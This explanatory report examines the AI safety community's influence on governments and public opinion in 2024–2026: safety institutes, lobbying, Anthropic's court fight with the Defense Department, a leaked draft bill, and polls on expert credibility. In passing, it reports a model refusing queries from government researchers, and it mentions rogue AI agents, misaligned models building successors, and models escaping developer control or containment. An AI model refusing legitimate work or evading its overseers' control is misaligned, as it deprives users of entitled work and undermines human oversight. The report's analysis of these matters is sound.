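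The American institute hired in the same way, and Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024. A month earlier VentureBeat, citing at least two anonymous sources, had reported that staff at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were threatening to resign over his expected appointment because they feared his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended his qualifications for some of the work. Christiano's competence was hard to dispute, since he had helped develop the standard method of training language models with human feedback, but this did not settle whether he would be impartial.

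People like Christiano give a government skills it could not quickly teach its own staff. They can question a company's safety claims without relying on the company to explain them. But the government still depends on companies for access to unreleased models, and in the United States this access is voluntary. TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, reports that President Trump chose a partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies examine models before release, rather than a strict industry-wide mandate. An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

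Shared assumptions are another risk. If the people who build, test and regulate models all learned the subject from one another, they may overlook the same dangers. Before he joined the government, Christiano had worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit whose evaluations team became METR, sat on the British taskforce's advisory board, and served as one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. In August 2026 he returned to running the Alignment Research Center, and in September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He remained a senior technical adviser at NIST but agreed to stay out of matters concerning OpenAI and out of model evaluations. This removes the direct conflict of interest but not the risk of shared assumptions, and NIST can no longer ask him about evaluations, the subject he knows best.

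Others have moved from government to companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang were at the British institute when they helped write the 2025 paper on keeping models' reasoning readable. Both then went to OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026. Their case suggests that former officials do not always become compliant employees. The bigger worry is officials still in government, who have a reason not to offend a company if they hope for a much better-paid job there.

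Some regulators make departing staff wait before they join a firm they have supervised. A similar rule might deter the people AI institutes most need. It would be less burdensome to record where each evaluator has worked and check whether evaluators judge their former employers' models more leniently than other models.

In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used to justify censorship and regulation. Both still tested models for dangerous capabilities, and the British one still funded alignment research. The governments had mainly dropped the word "safety", and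 Britain had also dropped the problems that most concern the AI ethics community. Work on weapons and cyberattacks probably survived because states already cared about both.

### Fellowships and advice

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, pays for people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that its fellows were in offices helping to write AI policy. Critics said the fellows would draw attention from present harms to distant catastrophes. They also feared that the fellows would favour licensing rules that suited the leading companies, to which Open Philanthropy had ties. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to one of Anthropic's founders, Daniela Amodei, as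 Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* notes.

Horizon replied that its funders do not choose the fellows or direct their work. Scientific societies have also paid for fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and few people object. These are good answers to the charge that donors give the fellows orders, but donors do not need to if the programme selects people who already share their view of what matters. Comparing an office's questions and bills before, during and after a fellowship would show whether the fellow made a difference.

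The criticism did lasting damage to the community's reputation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs [effective altruists] are the devil". The official also said that Silicon Valley sees them as barely to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a senator known for wanting to regulate big business.

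Safety advocates had some influence on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Politico reported that staff at RAND, a research organization, had helped draft the order, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. But the order also dealt with civil rights, job losses and foreign developers, so the safety community can claim credit for only part of it. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups with different aims to work on together.

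The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from 2021, regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for such rules, and the final Act of 2024 included them despite resistance from several governments. According to Transformer, safety advocates in regulatory bodies championed the Act's requirements for transparency and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. However, ChatGPT came out between the two versions and might have forced legislators to regulate general-purpose models even without the advocates' efforts.

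### Influence and access

In autumn 2026, after the Hugging Face hack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, Geoffrey Hinton and Nate Soares of MIRI both met members of Congress. In an account that thezvi reproduces, Soares says he had arranged to see one representative, but others kept joining until there were about six. They asked him how much time they had and what they should do. Soares said he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention. The meeting is evidence of how frightened these politicians were, but not of what they did afterwards.

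Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, became worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, met both writers at MIRI's offices in February. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that in September Casar and Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. This is good evidence of influence, because MIRI had argued for a halt long before any member of Congress proposed one. But Sanders already distrusted technology billionaires, so he may have needed little persuading.

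Other legislators responded more to events. Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. According to LawAI, a legal research group, she wrote that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity had motivated her. If researchers ran the tests behind the announcement, they may still have contributed to her decision, though a list of meetings would not show it.

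A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on rogue AI agents, where the heads of METR and Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo testified. One blogger who watched the whole hearing reported that most senators knew the details of recent incidents and understood why a misaligned model might build a worse successor. Every senator there seemed to want stricter liability and new legislation. But they had chosen to attend a hearing on rogue AI, and the blogger was delighted to hear his own concerns discussed, so his account is weak evidence about the rest of Congress.

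A policy that survives a change of government is better evidence of influence than a well-informed question. Haas expected specialists' advice to last longer when they took government posts. The British institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, which fits his theory. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on his first day in office in January 2025, but the American institute survived under a new name. An organization with staff and useful tests seems harder to remove than an executive order.

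### The campaign against safety advocates

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until 2026. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation. The following month the White House circulated a draft order that proposed a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some broadband money to a review of each state's rules. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the draft's claim that such laws were the work of proponents of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The wording is so close to Sacks's that he or his office may well have written it.

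Companies and investors opposed safety advocates in elections. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding, and aimed to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose the rest. An early target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law. By spring 2026 Leading the Future claimed to have raised $140 million, but had reported only a little more than $75 million.

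In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Meta put $65 million into its own political campaign but later withdrew $25 million, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In November the Democrats, many of whose leaders wanted an AI law, won both houses of Congress.

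Voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats, so the result does not show that the industry's money failed. A super PAC can also succeed without defeating anyone, if legislators drop a bill for fear that the group will target them next. Studying the bills that legislators planned and then abandoned might reveal this, but they rarely explain such decisions in public.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

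In the most serious conflict, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the court's ruling, which a LessWrong user posted as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic's reason was that Claude could not yet be used safely for either purpose. The department said it had no plans for either, but it objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations.

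On 27 February 2026 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which meant that military contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
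| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Section 3252 of the military code | Temporary order for Anthropic, which also suspended Trump's ban |
| August | The same court | Section 3252 | Full ruling for Anthropic |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Ruling for the department, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's reasons for the designation, which it usually applies to foreign intelligence agencies and terrorists, were probably a pretext. She wrote that its real motive appeared to be "unlawful retaliation", Breaking Defense (2026) reports. She added that the military "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Her order states that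 the department was free to move to another supplier (Lin, 2026). In August her court found that the designation broke the law and violated the company's right to free speech.

The appeals court in Washington applied a different law and asked only whether the department had acted reasonably. It accepted evidence that the model had refused queries from researchers at a government agency. It also relied on Anthropic's claim that a possible department operation would breach Claude's terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. The court held that Anthropic could be a risk without having bad intentions, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's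 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The judges still thought it mattered that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The appeals court did not dispute the California court's view that the first law requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. The California court also found unconstitutional retaliation for speech, but the appeals court rejected that argument.

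The department had a good reason to stop buying Claude, since a commander cannot make plans that depend on a tool that may refuse an order, but that is a weaker reason for forbidding contractors to use it. The ruling also creates a problem for safety researchers at any company that sells to the military, because they train models to refuse dangerous requests and a court has now accepted refusals as evidence that a model is a security risk.

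Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*), which the company had meant as arguments for regulation. The government also opposed a rehearing.

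Anthropic had support from outside the company. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter calling for limits on military AI, and more than 30 employees of rival companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in the California case in a personal capacity. When OpenAI made its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in protest. Neither Dean nor Kalinowski was a safety researcher, but the dispute involved surveillance and the use of force, which also worry engineers who have no interest in superintelligence.

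### The leaked draft bill

Researchers and their employers may agree that governments should regulate AI but disagree about who should be able to stop a company. Anthropic has often supported regulation. In 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI laws for ten years, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company backed the state's transparency law the same year. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the release of models that did not meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

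On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to congressional offices. It would have required developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire outside evaluators. The government could have halted a dangerous model, but only by a difficult route, which Wiblin and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describe:

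1. The commerce secretary would approve a detailed case that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
2. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
3. The Commerce Department would take the case to a federal court in Washington and prove that no milder measure would work.
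4. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would consider the harm that a halt might do to the developer and its users.
5. The order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove its case again to renew it.

The draft was weaker in several ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. It was also weaker than the principles that Amodei himself published on 30 November:

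| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models? | Evaluators with a government licence | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | State agencies or licensed outsiders, plus evaluators inside the company |
| Who can stop a model? | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, if capabilities pass set limits without matching safeguards |
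| Can states pass stricter laws? | Mostly not on frontier AI | Not on risk disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting | Yes |

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make it even harder for a court to block a dangerous model. One clause seemed intended to stop states from halting models themselves, although a drafting error left it without effect. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but warned that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

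Critics also liked parts of the draft. It allowed a court to halt a model that a company was using only internally, gave evaluators good access to information, and required companies to report a model that broke out of containment.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft turned proposals from June into legal language and left out newer ideas the company was still working on. He said that a court should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused, and that the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion came from California law. He promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate companies' ability to shut a model down.

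His point about the threshold is accurate but incomplete. California uses it mainly to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose, but in the draft it determines whether anyone can stop a model. thezvi points out that the Hugging Face hack would not have reached the threshold.

Anthropic had reason to fear giving the executive branch more power. The Trump administration had barred it from military work in February. In June, export controls forced it to withdraw two models for almost three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Wiblin accepts that officials hostile to Anthropic might use such powers to extract political concessions, but argues that the company could have guarded against this by letting state attorneys general also ask the court for a halt. That would have reduced the White House's control over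 the decision without making a dangerous model harder to stop. The draft did the reverse, so fear of Trump cannot be the whole explanation.

Other companies have similar priorities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a proposal OpenAI published in June explained how to override state laws in far more detail than how to measure danger. Companies benefit immediately from a single national rule, while tests and thresholds mostly burden them.

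The dispute is weaker evidence about Anthropic's own researchers. Most of the public critics worked for advocacy groups, and some employees may have agreed with the draft or known nothing about it. Parts of the safety community would also benefit from the critics' remedies, because a law requiring independent evaluation would create work for organizations such as METR and Apollo.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slowing capabilities until safeguards catch up. He still considered a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. One of his proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's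 *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The company also delayed training its next advanced model by at least six weeks, and had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow.

Bullock praised the essay but said that Anthropic had used its influence to support only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay recommended. As a test, he proposed that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. The company gives something up by delaying for six weeks, but it can reverse that decision at any time, whereas it could not reverse a law.

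### Expert influence and mass campaigning

For most of its history the community has tried to influence governments through experts rather than voters. Anton Leicht, a policy writer, defends this approach. He believes the community's main strengths are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could destroy both. In his view, organizers would have to take up issues such as data centres and child safety to attract a crowd, and might stop campaigning on extinction risk. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, fears that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would bring in passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and cites the dispute over how much water data centres use.

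Experts are also better placed to write a law that works. Whether a waiting period should last 14 or 90 days, for example, depends on how models improve and can't be decided through a demonstration.

Supporters of a mass movement reply that the gains from expert influence do not last. Trump rescinded Biden's order, and Europe moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the community will never match the industry's money unless it joins with people who oppose the companies for other reasons, such as workers worried about their jobs. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US draws from the climate movement the lesson that campaigners should not let an industry set the terms of debate. He thinks some safety researchers still treat certain AI companies as the good guys.

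AI safety does not have much of a mass movement so far. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest white men. The wider public is angry about AI, but mainly for reasons other than existential risk. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, every demographic group ranked that risk last among their concerns about AI. Leicht can take this as a sign that a popular movement would neglect extinction, but it also supports McCoy's position, because a concern that ranks last will probably not get into law without allies.

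Some of the anger has turned violent. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced in which he talked of burning down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Transformer argues that organized politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, noting that decades of climate campaigning have led to little violence against oil executives. This is plausible, but climate campaigners seldom claim that a handful of named executives may kill everyone within a few years.

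Public campaigning can also make experts less accurate. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey saw about a 10 per cent chance that "this technology kills us all". That figure also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Most viewers would not have noticed the difference, but an opponent could use it to discredit him.

The two approaches work better together than either side usually admits. Casar's bill came from a popular book, and the book's writers were ready to answer questions when frightened legislators wanted to talk. The atomic scientists also combined technical advice with public campaigning in 1945 and 1946. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks different tactics can help each other if everyone shares a broad goal, as climate groups do. The AI safety community does not yet have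 such a goal, because some members want to stop the companies and others work for them.

### Safety researchers and the state in China

The Chinese government restricts public protest, so researchers there cannot run mass campaigns. Most of the country's best-known safety researchers work at universities or institutes that depend on the state. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, is a dean at Tsinghua University. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, chairs a committee that advises the government on AI governance. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In February 2025 several such institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in meetings with foreign safety institutes.

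These Chinese researchers have more access to government than most of their American colleagues, but their influence is harder to measure. Yao and other Chinese scientists have signed joint statements with Bengio, Hinton and Russell on dangers that no country should allow, such as AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. The scientists may have contributed to this decision. But the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the leadership may have been as concerned with political control as with runaway AI. Outsiders also rarely see drafts of Chinese policy, so they cannot trace a sentence back to the researcher who suggested it.

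Official talks may provide better evidence of the scientists' influence. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If Beijing gives scientists such as Yao or Zeng a role in running it, or adopts their definition of an incident, that would show more influence than another joint statement would.

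## Experiments and polls on whether expert warnings are believed

Critics of mass campaigning, such as Anton Leicht, fear that it could make the AI safety community lose credibility. Social scientists have tested this fear for other experts, mostly climate scientists, by showing people different statements and asking how much they trust the speaker. They found that trust depends heavily on what the expert asks for.

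### Scientists who recommend a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment with more than 1,200 American adults, which they published in 2017. Each participant read the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. In the mildest version, he only reported a finding, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the air. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, or backed a specific measure. Participants then rated his competence, integrity and goodwill, and the credibility of scientists in general.

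One of Kotcher's co-authors reports in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that Wilson kept his credibility even when he called for coal-fired power plants to cut their emissions. He lost some only when he called for more nuclear plants, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the loss was slight. The team thought people might be reacting to the particular policy rather than to a scientist recommending one.

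About 200 people saw each version. That is enough to detect a fall of roughly 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary), but the experiment could easily have missed a fall half that size. A Facebook post is also a milder form of campaigning than a march or a newspaper article. Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings but warned that they were not "a green light" for scientists to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

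A Dutch experiment found that advocacy can even raise a scientist's credibility slightly. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 people an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he kept to the facts, and in the other he told readers to get rid of their tiles and said he had removed his own. The advocate scored higher on credibility by less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, mainly because readers found him more sensitive and caring. But people who worried little about climate change rated the advocate slightly lower than the neutral professor. Garden plants are an uncontroversial subject, so the result may not hold for a scientist who wants to restrict a major industry. Reynolds (2024), in *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?*,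 describes a study in which joining climate protests did not damage researchers' credibility among students.

Every participant in Kotcher's experiment and the Dutch one read the words of a qualified scientist, so neither experiment shows that credentials make a warning persuasive. To test that, researchers would have to attribute the same words to someone without a degree. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky also pointed out to Eos that being credible is different from changing minds. The Dutch readers trusted the professor, but those who read his appeal felt no more inclined overall to do anything about their own gardens.

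### A journal that endorses a candidate

An expert who takes sides in an election can lose far more trust. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, criticizing Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Both messages reminded participants that *Nature* is one of the world's most prestigious journals. The main analysis covered the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump:

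| Outcome | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 standard deviations | +0.11 |
| Belief that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Belief that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Belief that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (could be chance) |

The loss of trust also changed people's behaviour. Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who had read about the design asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with about 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

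Zhang uses a scale proposed by Donner to explain why Kotcher's result was different. At one end, a scientist reports facts. Further along, the scientist recommends a policy, and near the far end, the scientist asks people to use a particular political tactic, such as voting for one candidate. The risk to the scientist's reputation rises along the scale. Wilson never went beyond recommending policies, and Kotcher's participants rated all his posts as more scientific than political.

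This is probably the main reason, but the experiments differed in other ways too. Zhang studied a famous journal, which readers may expect to be impartial, while Wilson was an unknown individual. Surprise also seems to matter, since the endorsement damaged trust two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely as among those who had fully expected it. American politics had also become more bitter between 2014 and 2021.

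Some of the difference may come from how the researchers analyzed their results. If Zhang had averaged Trump and Biden supporters together, the fall in the belief that scientists are well informed would have been only about 0.02 standard deviations. Kotcher's experiment was too small to detect either that or the larger fall among Trump supporters. It is therefore good evidence that policy advice does not badly harm the scientist who gives it, but much weaker evidence that it does no harm to other scientists. Zhang's experiment measured trust only once, minutes after people had read the message, so nobody knows how long the loss lasted.

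### Applying these results to AI researchers

Most of AI safety researchers' requests are policy recommendations, such as testing models before release or making companies report incidents. If Kotcher's result applies to them, they can make these requests openly without losing much credibility. MIRI's call to halt development is riskier because it is specific and less popular. Donating to election campaigns is more like *Nature*'s endorsement, although a group that supports candidates from both parties should do less harm than one that supports only Democrats.

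AI researchers start from a lower level of trust, however. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of American adults to rate scientists from 1 to 5, where a higher score is always better:

| Item | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
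| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all items | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

People doubted AI scientists' values and caution much more than their competence, so another degree or prize would do little to win them over. The survey asked about AI scientists as a single group, so respondents may have been thinking of the people who build AI rather than those who warn about it. Someone who gives AI scientists a low score for unintended consequences may be more willing than most to believe a safety researcher. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5 per cent of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes.

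The small gap between liberals and conservatives is good news for safety researchers. Trust in *Nature* fell because Trump supporters saw it side with their opponents, but most people do not yet associate AI scientists with either side. Researchers could lose this advantage. Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take an active part in policy, according to Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024), so even neutral advice may please one party more than the other.

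Van Sebille and colleagues cite experiments by Shahzeen Attari and others in which climate scientists lost much of their credibility when people learned that they used a lot of energy themselves. An engineer at an AI company who warns about superintelligence while helping to build it is in a similar position. If the comparison holds, people would probably believe a warning more readily from someone who has resigned than from someone who has stayed, even if both know the same facts.

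An experiment could test whether the speaker affects how persuasive a warning is by giving people the same warning from a current employee, a former employee, a professor or an activist. It would need about 400 people per speaker, or 1,600 for all four, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two speakers. It should also include a version with no named speaker, to show whether any of the four is more persuasive than the warning alone.

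### Whether extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms

Existing experiments on AI warnings have varied the message. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

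The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These are modest changes, but they show that even a few headlines can make the danger seem more real to the public. (Field's reading experiment on AI researchers was too small to detect a change of this size.)

Reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would support critics who call existential risk a distraction. But the result narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment showed no such effect. In every group, people considered present harms more likely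 than existential ones.

This is good evidence that readers can worry about more than one danger at a time. It does not settle the argument over money and attention, because participants rated each danger separately and could give them all high scores. Researchers could test the critics' complaint more directly by asking people to divide a sum of money between the two kinds of risk after reading the headlines.

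### Polls before and after September 2026

Most Americans were already cautious about AI before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026, which makes it harder to tell from the several polls taken in the following weeks whether the public listens to an insider. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72 per cent preferred to slow AI down, and that about three-quarters in each party thought it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

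Three later polls asked people to choose between care and speed. They appear in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*:

| Date | Poll | Chose care | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Axios Harris | 77% (get AI right, even if progress is slower) | 23% (advance quickly despite errors) |
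| December 2025 | Fox News, 1,001 voters | About 80% (develop it carefully) | About 20% (develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China) |
| September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults | 73% (safe and responsible development) | 23% (stay ahead of the rest of the world) |

The polls' questions differ too much to detect a small change in support for caution, but the results show no surge after Coxon resigned. The same Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, found that 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. The 55 per cent is lower than the 72 per cent of 2023, probably because people could more easily answer that they were unsure.

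Reuters/Ipsos also repeated one question from earlier polls. The share of Americans who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March. If the two polls were the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points. The rise may be real, but it is too small to prove that anyone's warning changed public opinion.

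Attention to AI seems to have changed much more than belief in the warnings. In a post that thezvi quotes, the pollster David Shor wrote that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In the same post, Shor put the share of voters who thought AI could well threaten humanity's survival at 64 per cent, no higher than the 2023 figure for a similar question. Many people may already have believed the warnings in a general way, and events in 2026 may have made them think about the danger more often. This can matter to politicians even if nobody changes their mind, because voters seldom punish politicians over issues they aren't thinking about.

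People also want less drastic action on AI than some campaigners do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews conducted on 16–18 September with 2,051 adults, found that most feared AI models would act on their own to harm people. Yet very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because respondents thought the country had to compete with China.

Opinion on AI also shows signs of a party divide. An Associated Press-NORC poll published in October found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with only about half of Republicans, though large majorities of both wanted the government to keep AI under human control. If the divide grows, the risk that Zhang measured will increase for experts who support one party's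 candidates.

Even the jump in attention cannot be credited to Coxon alone, because METR's report on the Hugging Face hack and the executives' statements in favour of a slower pace both came within two weeks of his resignation. By 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Data centres had also become an issue in the midterm elections. All of this happened between a poll in August and another in late September, so comparing the two polls cannot separate the effects.

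The causes may also have worked together. Thezvi thinks public concern was already accelerating after the hack and that Coxon's resignation brought it to a tipping point. If so, the hack may have made Coxon's warning believable, and his warning may have made an obscure technical incident seem personal and urgent. He may also have helped prompt the executives' statements, and so been indirectly responsible for part of their effect. Assigning each cause a separate share of the credit would then make little sense.

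Daily polls could narrow the question, since a rise in the few days between Coxon's post and the executives' statements could not have come from the statements. Researchers could also compare countries where the press covered both the hack and the resignation with countries where it covered the hack heavily but hardly mentioned the resignation.
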